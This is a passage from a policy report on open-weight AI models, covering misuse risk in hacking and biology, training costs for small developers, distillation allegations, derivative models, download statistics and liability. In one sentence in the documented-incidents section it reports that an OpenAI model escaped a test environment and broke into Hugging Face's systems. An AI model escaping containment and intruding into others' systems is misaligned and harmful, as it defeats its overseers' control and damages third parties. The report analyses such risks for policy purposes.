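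The $1,000 is only part of what Ament and colleagues spent on the Firefox work. The total was more than $100,000, including the cost of building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. They spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, all of which failed. A real attacker would also need to lure people to the page. Even so, very few people could have done this work a year earlier. When Anthropic ran a comparable experiment earlier in 2026, Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox repairs. Anthropic controlled who could use that model, but nobody controls who uses GLM-5.3.

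Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model significantly strengthens malicious hackers, but they acknowledge that it can also help people secure their own systems. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though their view of the model's abilities is close to Epoch's. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

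### Can they help make biological weapons?

The evidence on biology is weaker, consisting of tests and forecasts rather than incidents. The worry is that a model could give someone with moderate training an expert's practical knowledge, such as how to fix a failed experiment. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites a warning in the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

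OpenAI ran one of the more serious safety checks before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks, to see how much damage a determined person could do with it. They concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

That is a sensible test, since a model that adds nothing to what people can already get does little extra harm. But as Özcan and colleagues point out, the baseline shifts as new models are released. Each developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, yet the total increase after several releases may be large. By April 2026 the best open-weight model scored 11 points higher on Epoch's general index than gpt-oss-120b, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar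 ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's reassuring result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. AISI also cautions that its cyber results can't be used to judge other abilities.

### Harm that has already happened

The abuse images are the clearest case of harm from open-weight models, and making them did not require a near-frontier model.

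The cases involving language models are less clear. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. It does not name the model, so the attack cannot count as documented harm from open weights.

Criminals are interested in these models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions don't show that anyone has used the model in an attack.

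Several of the best-documented incidents involved closed models. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did almost all the hacking. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have planned attacks using mostly closed AI, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, citing the New York Times.

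Incidents with closed models are easier to document, so this list does not show that closed models do more harm. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its service. If the attackers had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, Z.ai would have seen nothing, and investigators might never have learned which model they had used.

Still, a large wave of attacks would be hard to miss, whatever model the attackers used. In September 2026, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, and suggested that criminals don't bother with them because years-old flaws still work. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued earlier in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, despite predictions of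 disaster. By the end of October, researchers had disclosed a rush of critical flaws in popular software, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was dealing with a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert largely stood by the argument, though nervously, and did not link the Binance incident to an open-weight model.

Lambert's evidence counts against the most dramatic forecasts, which implied fast and obvious damage. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for only two months and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just afterwards.

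### Could the user pay for the harm?

If users could always afford to compensate their victims, the law could often require only the person who chose to do harm to pay. For much everyday misuse, the user could in principle afford to. The fraudster who emptied the pensioner's account, for example, could repay her if the police found him before he spent the money.

The Firefox experiment suggests that the damage from an attack could quickly exceed what one person can pay. Firefox has about 200 million users. If an attack reached one in every 100,000 of them and cost each victim $100 in stolen money, lost time and repairs, the 2,000 victims would lose $200,000 in total, which would ruin most individuals if they had to pay it. If it reached one user in 100, the total would be $200 million. The $100 and the shares of users are assumptions, and a quick update from Mozilla could keep the number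 of victims low. But the attacker's computing cost only about $1,000, so a person needs very little money to cause losses this large.

A court may be able to seize stolen money from a thief, but someone who wipes a hospital's records for revenge gains nothing to seize, and the hospital still has to pay for the recovery. If a biological attack killed many people, no individual could pay even a small fraction of the loss.

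## Could a small group train one?

A small group can train a capable language model from scratch, but not one of the best. In January 2026 the American startup Arcee AI released a 400-billion-parameter model after spending $20 million. The model was about a year behind the leaders on one hard test. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably cost well over $100 million to train.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

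In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. Its final training run cost $5.6 million, a figure widely misreported as the full cost of building the model.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how DeepSeek calculated the cost of training the model. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or just under two months on that cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million.

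The number is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that such a model should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours. But DeepSeek said its total leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

Trial runs often cost more than the final one. Developers train many smaller models to compare designs and data, and some runs fail. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories use most of their computing for experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on them than on final runs. In 2025 a story spread that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number wasn't official and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million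 Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

Data also costs money to collect, clean and sometimes buy. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of developing those.

Wages add to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year, about half what OpenAI and Anthropic pay. A team of a hundred people at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the price of the final training run.

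A rental price also doesn't show the cost of buying hardware. Assuming each H800 and its share of the surrounding equipment cost $30,000, DeepSeek's cluster cost about $61 million. DeepSeek could reuse it for later models, but a new developer would first have to raise the money or persuade someone to rent it a cluster.

### What a model costs in 2026

Arcee spent $20 million on four models in six months, according to the company's account in Interconnects. The figure is unusually complete, covering "compute, salaries, data, storage, ops". One of the smaller models was partly practice for the big one, Trinity Large.

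The final training run was a minor part of the $20 million bill. The Decoder reports that Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days, which is about 1.6 million GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour to a large cloud company that owns it. At that price the run would have cost $3.7 million. Arcee doesn't own a cloud and presumably paid more, but even double the price would be little more than a third of the total.

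The table compares the final training runs of several models. The GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b and Apertus come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. All costs except Trinity Large's assume $2 per GPU-hour, which *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes as close to the median 2026 rental price for the GPU it used. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so the GPU-hours are not directly comparable.

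| Model | GPU-hours in the final run | Rough cost of that run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million, H800 | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million, H100 | $4.2 million |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | About 6 million, H200 | $12 million |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 1.6 million, B300 | $3.7 million to $7.3 million |
| A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | About 23 million, H800 (estimate) | $46 million |

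The last row is an estimate from DeepSeek-V3's figures. Pre-training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses at once times the number of tokens it trains on. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at once, 2.8 times DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. If Moonshot trained it on 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, or about three times DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion, pre-training would have taken about 8.5 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's.

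Arcee's whole project cost roughly three to five times as much as its final training run. At that ratio, developing a model like K3.1 Pro would cost $140 million to $230 million. One startup's ratio is weak evidence, and the estimate may well be too low because it leaves out the growing cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, but in 2025 MiniMax used about 258,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning alone for its M1 model.

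An unfinished version of Arcee's Trinity Large scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. DeepSeek's R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out a year earlier, had scored 71.5%. Trinity Large was therefore at the edge of what counts as near-frontier. Arcee had raised only about $40 million in venture capital, so it also met this report's definition of a small independent developer.

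But Arcee spent about half of that capital on the project. Lucas Atkins, the company's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the team had aimed to match the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5. By the time Trinity Large was ready, though, Z.ai had released two improved versions, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7.

### Why large developers have an advantage

Almost all the spending on a model comes before anyone uses it, and copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. A developer that spends $200 million needs to recover $2 from each customer if it has 100 million customers, but $20,000 from each if it has 10,000.

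Progress also comes from many modest improvements, not a few brilliant ideas. Interconnects describes frontier development as "stacking medium to small wins" over time, with good infrastructure making them possible. The improvements include cleaner data, faster software and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If twenty independent improvements each cut the computing needed by 5%, together they reduce it to about 36% of the original (0.95²⁰).

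Finding twenty improvements means testing many more ideas that don't work. Atkins found that results from small, cheap tests don't always hold at full size. Arcee was already trying so many new things in one run that it left out two techniques DeepSeek had used, low-precision arithmetic and predicting several tokens at once. A richer company could have tested them separately.

Large companies can also get computing more cheaply. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs a large cloud company $1.22 an hour. At that price, the computing for Apertus would have cost $7.3 million instead of $12 million. A large company can also afford to repeat a failed training run, whereas Arcee said it doesn't "have infinite retries."

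Small developers can copy ideas that others paid to test. Arcee trained Trinity Large with an algorithm called Muon, partly because Moonshot had used it successfully in a much bigger model. Cloutier and colleagues argue that other laboratories eventually reproduce every major advance. Epoch AI agrees that ideas spread but doubts that this makes up for a tenfold difference in computing power, because large companies copy small ones too, and a new training run takes months even after everyone knows the method.

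In narrow fields, a small team can get much closer. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, using only high-level information about the design. Epoch AI gives the academic system an average score of 80.3% on a standard test, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The academics trained theirs on 64 GPUs for four weeks. Predicting protein shapes is mostly beneficial, but a small budget could also be enough for a specialised biological model with more dangerous uses.

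### Can distillation close the gap?

Distillation is the best-known shortcut. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. In the original method, the student also learns the probability that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they have to train on that. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

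Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 3,700 times as many. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. However, the smaller model must already be able to process language before it can learn much from these examples, so a small group must still pre-train a base model or make a derivative of someone else's.

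Distillation also transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test on which R1 scored 97.3%. On GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%, the student scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% on GPQA.

Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to broad frontier ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

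### The allegations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which would make good training data. Anthropic identified the companies partly from internet addresses and from account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

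In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The same month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of data acquired through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese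 government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not allege that it directed them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, but China's Ministry of Commerce did reply. In July it had already said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

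The ministry is right that distillation is common. Thinking Machines, for example, openly used data from a Moonshot model to train Inkling. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

At least some of the campaigns probably happened, given how detailed Anthropic's account is. But the number of exchanges, in the millions, doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim about Kimi K3. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of K3's strength, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tasks.

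Better evidence came in November, after American companies had made their models harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work, and another source partly blamed them for a delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Constantin (2026) relays both accounts in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The sources are anonymous, and new American restrictions on overseas computing could cause further delays. Still, safeguards against distillation would be unlikely to slow a company that gained nothing from distillation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, claims only that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

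A small group would get less from distillation than Moonshot does, because Moonshot also has billions of dollars for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Distillation is also becoming harder to use. Interconnects explains that the most valuable ingredients for coding agents are the practice environments in which a model learns, and a customer who sees only the model's answers can't copy these environments.

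A small group could legally distil an open-weight model with a permissive licence, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The resulting model would usually be weaker than the original, which anyone can already download, so distillation adds little danger unless the resulting model gains a new speciality.

### Training across many sites

Most large training runs keep their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing the changes. This reduces traffic between sites so much that an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

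The American startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with chips on three continents. It published the model in November 2024. Nous Research, another American startup, began training the 40-billion-parameter Consilience in May 2025 and planned to use 20 trillion tokens. In March 2026 a project called Templar, which pays contributors in cryptocurrency, released Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

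As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, Covenant-72B about 5 × 10²³ and DeepSeek-V3 about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The estimate for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is 2.8 × 10²⁵, roughly 60 times as much as Covenant-72B. On standard tests, Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was already behind the frontier when it came out in July 2023.

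Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, from November 2025, is larger and much stronger, with 106 billion parameters. But the company built it from one of Z.ai's base models and trained it on a single cluster of 512 GPUs rather than across many sites.

Spreading training across many computers lets people pool chips they already have, but it doesn't reduce the computation required. Someone still has to provide millions of GPU-hours and the electricity. If thousands of people ever pooled enough chips to train a near-frontier model, a court might struggle to decide who its developer was.

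### Public and charitable computing

The Swiss universities behind Apertus didn't have to rent chips because the national supercomputing centre provided them. They used 4,096 H200s for about 6 million GPU-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3, and ended up with a weaker model. One reason is that Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, so each token required nearly twice as much arithmetic as in V3. DeepSeek had already tested its more efficient design in an earlier model, which gave it experience that free computing doesn't provide.

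According to Epoch AI, Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, partly through distillation. But Olmo 3 is not near the frontier.

Many research groups can afford to train a small model. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, recalled that a 1-billion-parameter Olmo took about 11 days to train on 128 H100s. That is about 34,000 GPU-hours, or $68,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A government could easily afford a $200 million model, but a developer with that much public money would no longer be small and independent.

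### What could change the answer?

The cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability is falling as chips and methods improve. If it falls by two-thirds a year, a model that costs $180 million today would cost $20 million in two years, the amount Arcee spent. Running a model of a given ability is getting easier too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs caught up with the performance of frontier models within a year.

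Small groups may therefore soon be able to train models with the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By then, anyone will have been able to download K3.1 Pro itself for years. The bigger worry is that a small group could independently develop a more dangerous ability that governments have kept out of public releases, and undo their efforts by uploading a single model.

Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its GLM-5 from February. Constantin reports that if Moonshot lost its overseas computing entirely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If a chip shortage could slow a company worth tens of billions of dollars that much, a startup with $40 million has little chance of keeping up.

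AI that does research could help small groups by replacing some of their most expensive staff. In the month-long project on computer models of cells mentioned above, AI agents did research under human direction for $7,703, including $4,040 for GPUs and about $3,300 for the use of DeepSeek's models. The project was far smaller than training a large language model, but a few years ago the wages alone for a month of research would have been more than $7,703.

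The largest companies can use AI researchers too, and they can run more of them, on better models, with more chips for experiments. Epoch AI expects this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

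## What do small and independent developers do?

Most small and independent developers adapt models that large organisations have trained. They fine-tune a model for a task or a language, compress it so that it runs on cheaper machines, or repackage it for a particular program. Their versions get a large share of the downloads on Hugging Face, which can make it look as if independents train most open-weight models. Other small developers build tools or test models.

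### Fine-tuning

A small fine-tuning job should cost a hobbyist tens or hundreds of dollars. One example is retraining a model with 8 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on 100 million tokens of text, about as much as 750 novels. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this job would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each of DeepSeek's GPUs averaged about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour while training V3. At that speed, the job would take about four GPU-hours and cost $8 at $2 per GPU-hour. The higher estimate allows for a hobbyist's less efficient set-up and possible failed attempts.

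Good training examples can cost far more than the computing. If a clinic paid a doctor $5 to check each of 5,000 sample answers, it would spend $25,000.

Many modifiers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's weights are stored in large grids called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in the original matrix. This mainly saves memory, so the training fits on a smaller GPU. The adapter is also small enough to share easily. After Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made adapters and similar add-ons for it, many of them to imitate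 an artistic style.

AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) counts more than 1,700 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and more than 1,100 of a Google model with only 270 million parameters. Small models dominate its ranking, probably because many people adapt them on hardware they already own.

Most developers who modify existing models start from one of a small number of them. A Korean think tank found that accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and that 49.3% of them started from a Chinese model, up from 1.2% in 2023. Only 14.9% started from a South Korean one. Ma (2026) reports these figures in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article for a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper has an interest in the story, but the figures come from the Korean study.

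### Compressing and repackaging

Developers usually compress a model by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. They often publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, it takes up about 15. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3 × 0.1, or 0.3. This rounding usually makes the model slightly worse.

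Quantisation needs far less computing than training, and it lets many more machines run a model. AI World reports that a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory can run a 30-billion-parameter coding model at a usable speed, and that a gaming GPU costing about $1,500 can run Microsoft's Phi-4.

Rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits can't make the strongest models run on a laptop. Moonshot's download of Kimi K3 already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, and the model is so large that rounding it further to fit in a laptop's memory would leave it useless.

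One of the most popular derivatives of recent years is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC. Meta trained the base model, Llama 3.2 1B, and then trained it further to follow instructions. MLC, an open-source project for running models on phones and in web browsers, converted the result to its own format. In the name, "q4" means that each weight takes 4 bits, and "f16" means that the arithmetic uses 16 bits. The conversion shrinks the file from about 2.5 gigabytes to less than 1. Everything the model can do comes from Meta's training, but MLC's work lets it run where the original would be awkward or impossible to use.

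Repackaging can change a model even less. Wan_2.1_ComfyUI_repackaged, another of the most downloaded models, is Alibaba's video generator with its files arranged for ComfyUI, a free program for making images and video.

The people and companies that modify others' models range from hobbyists to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures. The chip maker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but trained no base model of that size.

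### Tools and testing

Some independents mainly help other modifiers. Unsloth, for example, publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Alibaba and Google. Many modifiers therefore start from an intermediary's copy instead of the developer's original.

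University researchers often use open-weight models without publishing a new one. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used in their work. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several model families included at least one open-weight family. Of the papers that used only one family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer no longer supports it.

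### Who gets the credit for a download?

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, the most thorough study of downloads from Hugging Face, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For models created in the last year of that period, individuals with no stated organisation had 33.8% of downloads. An account called lmstudio-community had 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. All American organisations together had 15.8%.

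Those numbers don't show that independents have overtaken the big laboratories, because the ranking credits a download to whoever uploaded the file. A download of the compressed Llama, for example, counts for MLC and not for Meta. The lmstudio-community account publishes compressed copies of other organisations' models for LM Studio, an app that runs models on a personal computer. Together with two other accounts that do similar work, it had over 22% of the year's downloads.

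The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% of the market contributes more than half of the 0.30.

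The shares of the top ten uploaders in the study's last year imply a concentration index of about 0.05, the same as for a market with 20 equal firms, so by that measure no uploader dominates. The study found that concentration fell sharply after 2022 but started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a very different impression. It tracks about 1,500 main language models and credits each to the organisation that released it. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. The report also finds that Qwen was the base model for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. That share alone would add 0.48 to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of base models.

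The two studies differ in almost every choice of method:

| | *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000, of every kind | About 1,500 language models |
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| What counts as a download | At most one per user per day | Any request for a model file |
| Who gets the credit | Whoever uploaded the file, in the ranking above | The organisation behind the main model; derivatives count towards their base model |
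| Compressed copies | Included | Left out of derivative counts if made for running on personal machines |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies assign credit. If a student fine-tunes Qwen3-8B and uploads the result, its downloads count towards the independents' share in the first study, while the upload counts as one more model built on Qwen in the second. Independents publish many of the files that people download, but a few large organisations trained the underlying models.

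*Economies of Open Intelligence* also counted downloads with derivative models credited to the developers of their base models. Even then, the share held by developers outside the top 20 grew to more than half. That share may still overstate independent training, because the study's family tree covers only 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which have about half the downloads. Many derivatives outside the tree would still have counted as their uploaders' own work. Developers outside the top 20 also aren't necessarily small, since they could include a large company with one modest release.

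The number of derivatives depends just as much on definitions. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with Qwen in its tags. In August the site's count was 151,448, while Rai (2026), writing for Bloomberg, reported more than 300,000. By the end of November the site's count was over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). None of these figures shows how many people make derivatives, because one person can upload the same model at six levels of compression.

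### What download counts can't show

A download doesn't mean that anybody used the model. Software developers often run automatic tests that download a small model each time. The tests for one popular program for running language models download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Interconnects found jumps of more than 10 million downloads for a single small Qwen model. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the most downloaded model in July 2026 had 255 million downloads. That model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, and it doesn't write text.

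Download counts can also be too low, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Lambert and Brand therefore looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the tokens handled by the leading open-weight models on OpenRouter. The phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, mostly from a model released the month before. Neither company came close to Qwen in downloads. Chinese models led on both measures, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the ranking of companies.

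Most uploads get almost no attention. By July 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to contain real weights. Only 66,909 had two or more likes. Among those, the rankings by downloads and by likes matched only loosely, with a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

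Hugging Face has also reported that 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the figure in rounded form. This looks like a mistake. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 49.6% is the share of downloads that went to 2,875 models, each of which was among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Downloads are still very concentrated, but less so than Hugging Face reported.

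The biggest problem with using downloads in a debate about dangerous models is that most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Independent developers could therefore have most of the downloads without having trained any model that can break into a computer network. A rarely downloaded model can also do great harm, because an attacker needs only one copy.

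### Which harms and benefits are their own?

A modifier is causally responsible for the difference between the derivative and the model that anyone could already download. The rest comes from the base model. Suppose a fraudster asks for 100 messages posing as a bank. The original Inkling refuses 90 of the requests, and the hobbyist's version refuses 20. The hobbyist's change therefore accounts for 70 of the 80 messages the fraudster gets. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would be harder because the fraudster could have switched to another model. If a model that refused just as few requests was already easy to download, the hobbyist's version added very little.

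By this test, small developers create some serious harms themselves. The worst example is the modified image models that people use to make child abuse material, because somebody had to adapt a general image generator for that purpose or remove its safeguards. Removing a language model's refusals is another example. A small budget doesn't limit the damage much, because these changes are cheap and one upload can supply everyone who wants the modified model.

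They also create benefits that large companies have little reason to provide. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A farmer who treats a diseased crop early may also protect the neighbours' fields, but the model's developers can't charge the neighbours for that. Academic testing has similar benefits.

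Compressing a model changes who can use it and who can stop them, although it adds no new ability. A doctor can run a compressed model on a laptop and keep patients' records there instead of sending them to a cloud company. But the same model also lets a fraudster work without a hosting company that could close the account. Both effects result from the modifier's work, though they are limited for the largest models, which need expensive machines even when compressed.

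The most dangerous abilities come from the base model. If someone fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to answer questions in Korean, the new version can probably still attack Firefox, because Z.ai's training gave it that skill. Developers who modify a model may not know it has such a skill, and they usually don't have the original training data to check. The Open Source Initiative says that without the data and code, the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

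Good decisions spread the same way. If Alibaba filtered hazardous biology out of Qwen's training data, every model built on that version would start without it, including the thousands whose makers had never thought about biology. Because 69% of new derivatives are based on Qwen, one decision at Alibaba before release could affect more models than thousands of modifiers acting separately afterwards.

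## Who should pay when a product is used to harm others?

Someone who uses a product to hurt another person should pay for the damage. If the damage is more than that person could pay, economists have made a good case for charging the rest to the manufacturer. This works only if the manufacturer has enough money to pay and some way to make the product safer. Small developers of AI models may not have the money.

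### When it doesn't matter who pays

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3, three destroy $6 and four destroy $10. The third steer adds $3 of damage.

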